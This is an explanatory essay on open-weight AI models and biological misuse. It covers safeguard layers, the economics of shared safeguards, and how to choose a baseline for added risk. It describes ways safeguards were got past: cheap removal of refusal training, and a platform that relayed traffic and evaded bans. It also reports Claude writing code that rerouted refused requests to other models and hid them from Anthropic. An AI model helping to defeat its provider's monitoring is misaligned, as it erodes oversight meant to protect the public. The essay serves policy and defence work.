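# Open-weight AI release and shared safeguards against biological misuse

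## What open weights change about safeguards against biological misuse

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use the more familiar hosted models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, only through a provider's servers, so the provider can filter what goes in and out, watch for abuse and withdraw access. This difference matters especially for the risk that an AI model might help somebody make a biological weapon. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, but several of the most important ones work only while the developer keeps the parameters private.

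Concern about biological misuse began to shape product releases in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added precautions to new models that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. The companies did not wait for proof that the models were dangerous. Anthropic's tests, for instance, had not definitively shown that Claude Opus 4 crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. All of these models were hosted, so the companies could put the new protections on their own servers.

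### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They hold the patterns the model has extracted from its training data, including facts and ways of reasoning, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the finished model. Bengio and colleagues order the options for sharing a model from closed to open. In the most closed option, the developer lets nobody else use the model. Next come hosted models, which people use through an app or a programming interface. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own examples, but the provider still runs the machines. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights themselves on the internet.

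A fully open-source release also includes the training data and code, with no restrictions on use. Such releases are rare. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives OLMo, from the research institute AI2, as an example, and a Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its data and training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. For biological risk, publishing the weights is the decisive step because it gives people a working model. Publishing the data as well mainly helps outsiders check what the model learned from.

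People have good reasons to want open weights. Researchers can inspect and test a model directly, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and developers with little money can adapt a model to a language that no large company serves. Hosted safeguards also sometimes block legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with hosted Claude models, but the safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack. The staff used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

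### The layers of protection, and which of them survive

Refusal training is the safeguard built into the weights. After the main training, the developer trains the model further until it declines dangerous requests. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biosecurity, stresses that this changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. Input and output filters are separate programs that run on the provider's servers. The input filter checks the request before the model processes it, the output filter checks the answer before the user sees it, and either can stop the exchange.

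Account monitoring lets the provider look across many conversations for a pattern that no single message would reveal, and then act against the person. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. With vetted access, the provider checks who somebody is and why they need a capability before granting full use. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, argued for this approach in an October 2026 interview and pointed to human genome data, which scientists already share on similar terms.

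None of these layers is watertight, and researchers have got past the filters on hosted models. But the filter is still there afterwards, the attempt has left a trace under an account, and the provider can repair the gap for every user at once. Publication changes each layer differently:

| Layer | Where it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes with the download, but users can remove it |
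| Input and output filters | On the provider's servers | Disappear, unless whoever runs the copy installs new ones |
| Account monitoring | On the provider's servers | Disappears for private copies |
| Vetted access | At sign-up | Disappears, since anyone can download the file |
| Repair and withdrawal | On the provider's servers | Disappear, since old copies keep working |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | In the weights | Remain until a user supplies the missing material |

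Guerra's team found that removing refusal training from the open-weight models they tested was trivial and cheap. Refusal training still offers some protection because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many users have neither the skill nor the motive to tamper with a model. This protection is limited, because one skilled person can remove the refusal training and post the modified model for anyone to find. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take such copies down, which probably deters casual users, but they cannot delete copies stored on people's own computers.

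Two kinds of protection last better after a model's weights are released. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A company that hosts the model for paying customers can also filter and monitor their use, much as the original developer would. This second protection depends on customers staying with a careful host, and someone planning an attack has every reason to leave.

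### From intention to attack

An attack takes many steps even when a model has no safeguards left. Someone must form and sustain the intention, make a plan, obtain materials, design, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" in this process and lists technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain significant challenges for novices. Other people can also intervene at the later stages, for example when a maker of synthetic DNA checks an order.

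As an illustration, suppose a determined person has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of the five stages after intention, and the stages are independent. The chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. A model that guaranteed success at the planning stage would double that to about 6 per cent, while one that raised the chance at every stage to 80 per cent would increase the total to about 33 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and real stages are not independent, but the example shows why it matters a great deal whether AI helps only with planning. Its help seems to extend somewhat further. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems can troubleshoot laboratory errors and supply some of the practical know-how that people normally get from laboratory experience.

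How well safeguards work depends as much on who is attempting misuse as on the route they take. Opportunistic actors misuse only what is easy to get, while sophisticated actors have the skill and money to find substitutes or remove safeguards. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone individual but would not, by themselves, slow a state with a weapons programme.

### Four terms

Four terms used in arguments about open-weight releases can be explained with the example of a street of houses. Suppose burglars get into these houses through upstairs windows, and most households now lock their ladders in a shed.

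*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than the same person could with the internet and other tools. It can depend on the person's skill, just as a ladder helps a clumsy burglar much more than one who can already climb a drainpipe.

*Marginal risk is* the risk that releasing a model adds, compared with a stated baseline. A release adds a lot of risk if nothing comparable is available, but little if several comparable models already are. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about its marginal risk because they use different baselines.

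The lower burglary rate is a *public good* because one household's safety does not reduce its neighbour's, and nobody can limit the benefit to the households that paid for sheds. A household that leaves its own ladder on the lawn is *free riding*, which means it gets the shared benefit without contributing its share. It may have a good reason, such as letting honest neighbours borrow the ladder, and a developer who publishes weights may have a similar one. But the developer cannot recall the weights the way the household can take its ladder back in.

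### How far open models trail the frontier

Most of this can't wait, because the best open-weight models are months, not years, behind the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. On an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

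Two months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Moonshot promised to release the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and did so that day. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte file (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, though Moonshot conceded that it trailed the best of them.

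In the newest figures, from December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score to when that open model's weights were released. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by this measure. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, because the count rises daily until a better open model appears. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so these counts could understate the distance from the true frontier.

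Other estimates of the gap are longer. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind on nine benchmarks, including two with questions kept from developers. The use of these private tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warned that outside hosts sometimes run open models badly, which makes them look worse on private tests. The gap seems to be two to eight months, depending on the model and the test.

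These are measures of general ability, and the lag in a dangerous field could be longer or shorter. The best official figures concern cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that recent open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). Kimi K3 did worse on cyber tasks than its general scores would suggest. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A lag can also be partly deliberate. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then solved 81 per cent of the problems on one test, compared with 90.5 per cent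 for an unrestricted version, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports.

The cyber results don't carry over to biology, where fewer figures are public. Guerra describes the open-weight models her team tested as quite comparable to frontier models. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the November release, includes a table of benchmark scores. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.9. All six models in the table scored within three points of one another, so the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them. On Terminal-Bench-Science, also in the table, Kimi scored 38.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1, but neither benchmark measures how much a model would help with a biological weapon.

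Model size is a further obstacle to misuse, at least for now. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 needs 64 or more specialised chips, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's judgement that most people who hold the weights cannot run them. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of Mozilla's chart. A sophisticated group could rent the hardware, but an opportunist working alone would probably have to use a weaker model or go through a host that might monitor use.

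Hosted models are a few months ahead of downloadable ones, so a developer who restricts a hosted model cannot expect to keep similar general ability out of downloadable models for long. A developer about to publish weights can also point to strong models that are already available. This raises three questions. Who benefits from existing safeguards, given that some attackers can get around them and others would have failed anyway? May a developer who publishes weights rely on other developers' restrictions when the new release could supply what those restrictions withhold? What should developers, reviewers and governments do about a release that nobody can take back?

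## Working out whom a safeguard protects

When a hosted model refuses to help someone who wants to make a biological weapon, whether anyone is safer depends on what that person does next. If they give up, the refusal protects everyone the attack might have reached, whichever company's products they use. If they get the same help from another model, nobody benefits, although the first developer can at least say that its own product was not involved.

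Safety from an epidemic is a public good, like a lower burglary rate on a street, but it doesn't follow that every safeguard is one. How much safety a safeguard produces depends on which other models an attacker can reach and on what the safeguard does. It can deny help to people who ask, deter people from asking or continuing, or detect those who ask anyway. A careless competitor reduces each of these benefits to a different degree.

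### Three ways of combining effort

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many shared benefits do not add up like this. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. With a best-shot good, everyone gets the largest. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with the defence of a city:

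| Type of good | What everyone gets | City defence | Who sets the level when each party acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, as strong as the builders' combined work | The party with the most to gain for its costs |
| Weakest-link | X = the smallest x | One wall, as good as its lowest point | The party with the least to gain for its costs |
| Best-shot | X = the largest x | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | The party with the most to gain for its costs |

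The last column follows from a simple model. Each party chooses an effort x, which costs it c per unit, and gains v if the defence holds. The chance that the defence holds, P(X), rises with the overall level of defence X, but by less and less. A party acting alone adds effort until v × P′(X) = c, the point at which one more unit costs as much as it is worth to that party. When efforts add up, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, wants the highest X, and once it has provided that much, no other party has a reason to add more. In a weakest-link defence, X is set by the lowest effort, and anything above that is wasted, so the party with the lowest ratio limits everyone to its own level.

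Hirshleifer found that weakest-link goods suffer less from free riding than summed goods do, and that best-shot goods suffer more. Anyone who slacks on a weakest-link good lowers their own protection along with everyone else's, so they can't rely on other people's extra effort. With a best-shot good, everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for them.

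AI safeguards may not meet the conditions for this encouraging result. In the models, the people who contribute to the defence are also the ones who suffer if it fails, whereas most victims of an epidemic would have no connection to AI companies. The result also requires the contributors to be fairly similar. Varian shows that private effort in a weakest-link defence matches the social ideal when all parties have the same costs and benefits. When costs differ, each additional party tends to make the defence less reliable, because one of them is more likely to find safety expensive. This is a reason to consider how many organisations can train a capable model, as well as how careful the best of them are.

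### When one provider drops its safeguards

People who work on AI safeguards often treat denying help to attackers as a weakest-link good. FAR.AI, a research organisation, launched a ranking of safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which claims that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that safeguards vary greatly by company and kind of risk, so a terrorist stopped by one model could "shop around" for another.

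The damage done by the model with the weakest safeguards depends on how many people try more than one provider. In a hypothetical example, 100 people want help with a biological weapon and are spread evenly over five equally capable providers. Every provider's safeguards stop 90 per cent of them, so 10 people get help. If one provider then drops its safeguards, all 20 of its users get help, and the total depends on how many of the other 80 switch to it.

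| People who turn to the unguarded model | Share for whom it is good enough | People who get help | People the other four providers still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (nobody moves) | All | 28 | 72 |
| 40 (20 move) | All | 46 | 54 |
| 100 (everybody moves) | All | 100 | 0 |
| 100 (everybody moves) | Half | 55 | 45 |

In the second row, 40 of the 100 would-be misusers turn to the unguarded model, and all 40 get help. Of the 60 who stay with careful providers, 6 also get help, for a total of 46. The last row assumes that the 50 people whom the unguarded model fails to help go back to a guarded one, where 5 of them succeed. In all four rows, the number who get help is 10, plus 0.9 for each person who turns to the unguarded model and finds it good enough.

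The weakest-link account fits exactly only in the third row, where one provider has undone the work of all five. The second row is closer to what *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls a weaker-link good, where the least careful provider does disproportionate harm but the others' efforts still count. Anyone who argues that safeguards on hosted models are pointless because one unguarded model exists, or that a single careless release ruins everything, is assuming the third row.

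The table also shows that unchanged safeguards stop fewer people as misusers move to an unguarded model. The four careful providers stop 72 people in the first row and 54 in the second, with the same filters and staff. They also have less reason to improve. Originally, a provider that raised its success rate from 90 to 95 per cent would have stopped one more of its 20 misusers. Once all the misusers have moved, the same improvement stops nobody, while the provider's legitimate users still put up with any extra false alarms. One developer's release can therefore lower the return on other providers' spending on safeguards.

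The careless provider can restore its filters and bring the total back to 10 if it hosts its model, but not if it has published the weights.

### Who moves, and what they find

Skill probably most influences who moves. Suppose 20 of the 100 are sophisticated actors and the other 80 are opportunists. The second row could then describe a case where all 20 sophisticated actors choose the unguarded model, along with the 16 opportunists who used that provider anyway and 4 more who switch to it. Everyone the careful providers still stop is an opportunist. If a sophisticated actor were ten times as likely as an opportunist to complete an attack after getting help, the careful providers would stop 54 per cent of the people but only 19 per cent of the risk.

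That calculation may be too pessimistic about safeguards, because someone with real laboratory skill may not need the model much. Denying help matters most for people who could succeed only with it, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

The effort of switching models matters in a similar way, and for hosted models it is small. Boko Haram militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to University of Cambridge research described in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. They used them for propaganda and, in some cases, to design explosive devices. The research doesn't show that the militants switched models because of refusals, but a group already using five products can switch in a minute. Downloadable models are also easy to find. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 under a search term for models with their refusals removed. However,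 an opportunist without expensive hardware may be able to run only the weaker ones.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company's leading model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The Irish Times reports that Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer for them. A restriction like this withholds only the help that a person could not get elsewhere. If the unguarded alternatives are much worse at the task, the restriction protects people even when every attacker is willing to switch. As the alternatives catch up, it protects fewer people, even though Fable has not changed.

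Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains an example of each outcome. One researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safety filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it with two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model would have given. In another case, the operator of a platform for scientists built a mechanism to send a competitor's model any request that Claude would refuse. The bird flu researcher got less help after switching models, but the platform's customers may have lost nothing. That depends on how good the competitor's answers were, which Anthropic doesn't report.

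The weakest-link account holds for a person who knows that an unguarded model exists, can run it or rent access to it, keeps trying after a refusal, and eventually gets adequate help. A well-funded group will usually meet the first three conditions, but an opportunist could fail to meet any of them.

### Deterring attempts

Some people stop because a refusal makes the project feel harder or more serious. This can happen even when an expert could remove the safeguard, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes that possibility in its mathematical model of open-weight release. The benefit adds up across providers because each additional model that refuses by default stops a few more half-hearted people. Outsiders share the benefit as long as those people drop the idea instead of looking for another model.

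Other people stop because they are afraid of being caught. Because of that fear, one provider's monitoring can protect its competitors too. If some houses in a street have hidden alarms, a burglar who can't tell which ones may leave the whole street alone, including the houses without alarms. Hosted models are a little like this, because a user doesn't know what a provider looks for or when it will call the authorities. A private copy of an open-weight model removes that uncertainty. Its user knows that nobody is watching, so anyone worried mainly about detection has an obvious alternative to hosted models.

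There is hardly any direct evidence about how many people safeguards deter, because those who give up leave few traces. Those who persist are much easier to count. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform with the fallback mechanism, the operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under fresh identities. This shows how little a ban may deter a committed business with paying customers, but it is little evidence of how a ban would affect a frightened individual.

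### Detecting misuse

Detection comes closest to a best-shot good. If an attacker tries several providers, defenders need only one of them to notice and pass on a warning that somebody acts on. Suppose each monitored provider has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a particular person, independently of the others. Someone who tries three providers then has a 66 per cent chance of being spotted by at least one. Provider monitoring, however good, cannot spot someone who uses only a private copy of a model.

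Anthropic's disclosure is the most detailed public account of what such monitoring can find. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger biological properties. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The combination of topic and institution led Anthropic to investigate further than it normally would after a block, and it found the platform behind the request.

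The platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions, in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. It routed their traffic through machines in the United States to get around this restriction. It also used a zero-data-retention service, so nobody kept the content of the conversations. The developers themselves used Claude outside that service, through unofficial resellers and accounts with invented identities, and this activity revealed their plans. They described the scientists as customers who disliked being blocked.

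Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The other companies and the authorities therefore learned from a request that had reached only one provider, which is how a best-shot good should work.

The other four cases cover a wider range of activity and show where the filters stopped being useful. The second was the bird flu research described above. In the third, a reseller's account carried traffic from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application, in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, escape the immune system. The filter allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The fourth and fifth cases concerned venoms and toxins, mostly in research with medical aims.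 The filter allowed most of this work too, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these were experts working on new compounds. The warning sign in the fifth case was that the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins deliberately vague in official progress reports, which no biology filter would look for.

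It is hard to judge how alarming these cases are. Anthropic presents them as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do work with possible military uses, not that Claude has brought an attack closer. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check its reading of the cases because the identifying details are missing. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only through vetted access to hosted models. Its basic claim, that a provider with records can connect a blocked request to a network of accounts, doesn't depend on that conclusion.

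If the same scientists had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own institute's machines, the developer would have had no blocked request to investigate and no accounts to trace. It wouldn't have seen the relay traffic, the weeks of messages about bird flu or the instruction to be vague. It couldn't have banned anyone and would have had nothing to tell the authorities.

Anthropic describes a case from outside biology that falls between these situations. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a telephone surveillance system, probably for the state intelligence service, that ran on-premises using local models. Anthropic could see the design work and ban the account, but the ban had no effect on the system already in use. Someone who combines a hosted model with a private one may still leave a trace with the hosted model's provider, but how useful it is depends on which part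 of the work they do there.

Hosted models can have blind spots too. After the bans, the platform's scientists kept accessing Claude through zero-retention partners, and a hosted provider that keeps no content sees less of how its model is used. Some of the benefit is also less widely shared than it first appears. Knowledge of a suspicious network is easy to share, but a company can choose whom to tell, and competitors it doesn't warn gain nothing directly.

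A permissive alternative model makes misuse harder to detect as well as harder to prevent. After the first bans, the platform's developer rerouted biology requests to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a request Claude would reject still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described the task as fixing excessive refusals. The change got customers their answers, but it also meant that the next request like the one that had exposed the platform might never reach the company most likely to notice it.

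### Why loosening can pay

A developer might know all of this and still prefer weaker safeguards. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models behave in strategic situations, and one of its 1,535 scenarios is about this choice. Two fictional companies, OrionAI and NovaMind, are about to offer competing general-purpose models that are powerful enough for criminals to use in cyberattacks or biological threats. Each must decide whether to enforce strict safeguards, including identity checks, or quietly loosen them. The scenario ranks the outcomes in words. The table below converts these ranks to numbers, from 4 for a company's best result to 1 for its worst, with OrionAI's rank first in each cell.

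| | NovaMind is strict | NovaMind loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **OrionAI is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **OrionAI loosens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. OrionAI and NovaMind each do better by loosening, whatever the other does. Both therefore loosen and get their second-worst outcome, although both would have preferred to be strict together. The private gain from loosening comes from profitable customers whom a strict company turns away. A real developer could also save money on monitoring, receive fewer complaints about false alarms or, with open weights, gain wider adoption.

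The language model GPT-5.1 wrote the scenario to fit a template for this game, so it isn't evidence of whether real companies have these preferences. The scenario also says that a company that loosens its safeguards alone still benefits because its rival's strictness "blocks many bad actors overall", but that most malicious users move to the loose company. Both can be true only if a good number of attackers don't move.

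An example with illustrative figures shows how much depends on that assumption. The 100 would-be misusers are now divided equally between the two companies, and safeguards again stop 90 per cent of them. A company gains 60 points by loosening its safeguards, but each company loses 1 point, through scandal, regulation and shared danger, for every misuser who gets help from either one.

| OrionAI / NovaMind | OrionAI's points if nobody switches | OrionAI's points if everybody can switch |
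|---|---|---|
| Strict / strict | −10 | −10 |
| Loose / strict | 60 − 55 = 5 | 60 − 100 = −40 |
| Strict / loose | −55 | −100 |
| Loose / loose | 60 − 100 = −40 | 60 − 100 = −40 |

If nobody switches, the results have the same order as in the scenario, and a company always does better by loosening. If everybody can switch, OrionAI does better by being strict as long as NovaMind is strict, because −10 is better than −40. If OrionAI loosened alone, all 100 people could get help, and OrionAI would suffer the consequences like everyone else. This is a small example of Hirshleifer's finding about weakest-link goods, since a company can free ride on its rival's safeguards only while they still stop people. But once NovaMind loosens, OrionAI does better by loosening too, since its own safeguards no longer protect anybody.

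The result also depends on how much of the harm the companies bear. Suppose each loses only a tenth of a point for every misuser who gets help, because most of the damage from a biological attack would fall on other people. With full switching, a company that stays strict alongside its rival scores −1, and one that loosens scores 60 − 10 = 50. Both companies would rather be loose together than strict together. They no longer face a dilemma, and the losers are members of the public, whom the table does not include.

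### Reputation, liability and repeated dealings

Reputation can give a company more reason to maintain strong safeguards if customers, investors or regulators notice weak ones and punish it. Open weights make weak safeguards easier to notice, because outsiders can test a published model at any time, whereas a hosted provider might loosen its filters without telling anyone. This advantage disappears after an attack, because a hosted provider may have records linking the attacker to its model, while someone who used a private copy may leave no evidence of which model helped. The developer of that model may therefore suffer no damage to its reputation.

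Liability makes a company pay for harm that others suffer. Varian shows that when protection depends on the parties' combined effort, a fine equal to the other parties' losses can restore the right incentives, provided it falls on whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost. Such a fine doesn't generally work for a weakest-link defence, where everyone has to contribute, because parties that expect full compensation have less reason to maintain their own defences. Varian's remedy is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and a party pays for the failure only if it fell below that standard. Everyone then also knows what level of effort to expect from the rest. For AI safeguards, a court would have to decide what due care means for a model that cannot be monitored after release, and establish that the model contributed to the attack. A small developer might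 also be unable to pay for even a fraction of the damage.

Repeated dealings help because a company that loosens today may face looser rivals tomorrow. In the version of the game where nobody switches, a company that loosens alone gains 15 points once (5 instead of −10). If its rival then loosens for good, the company loses 30 points in every later round (−40 instead of −10). Staying strict is better if the company gives each round at least a third of the weight it gives the round before. A start-up that needs money this year, or a laboratory that expects one release to establish its reputation, may give later rounds less weight than that.

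The threat behind this cooperation is unpleasant, because the rival would be punishing a careless company by helping more people to misuse AI. Some company policies contain a mild version of this threat, in clauses that let the company relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a comparable model without one. Withholding contracts or technical cooperation would be a safer punishment. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) offers some encouragement by showing that, for weaker-link goods, some self-enforcing arrangements leave the parties better off than acting separately.

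The order in which parties act also matters. When parties to a weakest-link defence act in turn and can see what earlier parties did, Varian finds that they settle on the highest level of safety that the least motivated party would support. When efforts add up, acting in turn can reduce safety, because the first party may hold back and leave the work to the other. A developer that publicly commits to strong safeguards is therefore most likely to get others to follow if attackers can easily switch between models and its competitors know this. Even then, an early commitment cannot raise safety above the level that the least motivated developer will accept.

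Cobben and colleagues tested several such arrangements on AI models by adding a few sentences to each scenario. A message that the other party had signed a binding contract raised the rate of socially best choices by only 3 percentage points on average, while a recommendation from a trusted mediator raised it by 31. The contract's small effect makes sense in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where knowing that a rival will keep strict safeguards doesn't remove the temptation to loosen your own. But the models were responding to prompts, with no money or reputation at stake, so the figures are weak evidence about what would influence a company.

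All these remedies work better on hosted models than on open-weight ones. When rivals, customers or a court object, a developer that has published weights can only promise to behave differently with its next model.

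## Choosing the baseline for added risk

Developers who want to publish a model's weights often argue that the release adds little risk because people can already get similar help elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on the baseline, which developers have some freedom to choose.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed steps for making this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor should identify a specific threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, show what open models add, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. If a model can explain a dangerous laboratory technique, the assessor still has to ask whether a malicious user could have learned it from the internet, and whether something else would have stopped them anyway. Tse, Galeev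 and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, say that most current evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

"Existing tools" can refer to either of two baselines that Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they were inconsistent about stating which baseline they used.

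Suppose a novice has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2023, a 6 per cent chance with the best unguarded model available today, and a 6.5 per cent chance with a model that a developer is about to publish. The new model more than triples the novice's chances relative to the pre-AI baseline, but adds only half a percentage point to the post-AI baseline. The half point is what this one release would change, so it bears on whether blocking the release would achieve much. A developer who reports only that figure leaves out how far AI has raised the danger altogether, which a government would want to know when judging whether the total has become unacceptable.

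### Equal scores, unequal access

A post-AI baseline includes models that are "already available", so the estimate of added risk depends on how a developer interprets that phrase. For example, if a hosted model and an open-weight model had identical scores on every test of biological knowledge, the developer of the open-weight model could cite the hosted one as proof that the capability is already available.

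Suppose 100 people want to misuse a hosted model, and its safeguards stop 90 of them, so 10 get help. Another developer then publishes the weights of a model with the same test scores. Somebody removes its refusal training, and 30 of the 100 can find and run the modified version. All 30 get help, as do 7 of the 70 who stay with the hosted model. The number of people helped rises from 10 to 37, although a comparison of test scores would have put the added risk at zero.

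When a developer cites a weakness in somebody else's hosted model, the comparison gets worse with time, because the open release is permanent and the weakness could be fixed as soon as next week. If the hosted provider later repairs its filters so that nobody gets through, the number of people helped would fall to zero without the open release but stay at 30 with it.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They would judge a hosted model with its provider's monitoring and refusals in place, and an open-weight model by the greatest capability a well-resourced group could get from it through further training. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss in roughly this way, comparing a deliberately misused version with other companies' open models and its own closed ones.

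They also concede that hosted and open models differ less sharply in practice. Some customers can use a hosted model's fine-tuning service to override its safeguards, and the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that well-resourced actors are the main concern. If the safeguards are weak enough and the model is large enough, the developer's argument is nearly right. Suppose the hosted model had stopped only 20 of the 100 people, and only 5 of the 100 could run the open model, including one of those 20. Publication would then raise the number helped from 80 to 81.

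Their advice about how much testing to do is harder to reconcile with this reasoning. They recommend the most intensive checks for releases that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter ones for releases well below it. But a model can be well behind the best model with safeguards and still be the most capable one anyone can run without them. Leading open-weight releases are usually in that position, since they generally lag the closed frontier by two to eight months. For biological misuse, the more informative comparison is with the best model that already lacks working safeguards.

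An existing resource belongs in the baseline for a new model's added risk if it gives the same people adequate help with the same task, lacks effective safeguards, and will still be available next year. A published textbook meets these conditions, as does an earlier open-weight model that the same people can run. A hosted model meets them only to the extent that its safeguards fail.

A developer might instead use a rival's unreleased model as the baseline. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months, publishing now adds four months of availability, which could be a modest harm. But this argument depends on the forecast being right, and several developers can make the same forecast about one another. Three laboratories could each publish because they expected the other two to, even though none would have published without that expectation.

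### Reading safety into a quiet record

Some developers may be tempted to argue that if millions of people have used capable models and nobody has carried out a biological attack with one, the capability might be harmless.

An absence of recorded misuse doesn't show that the capability is harmless, because we would expect the same record if the capability were dangerous and the safeguards worked. In the same way, a street where households lock up their ladders may have no burglaries through upstairs windows even though ladders are useful to burglars.

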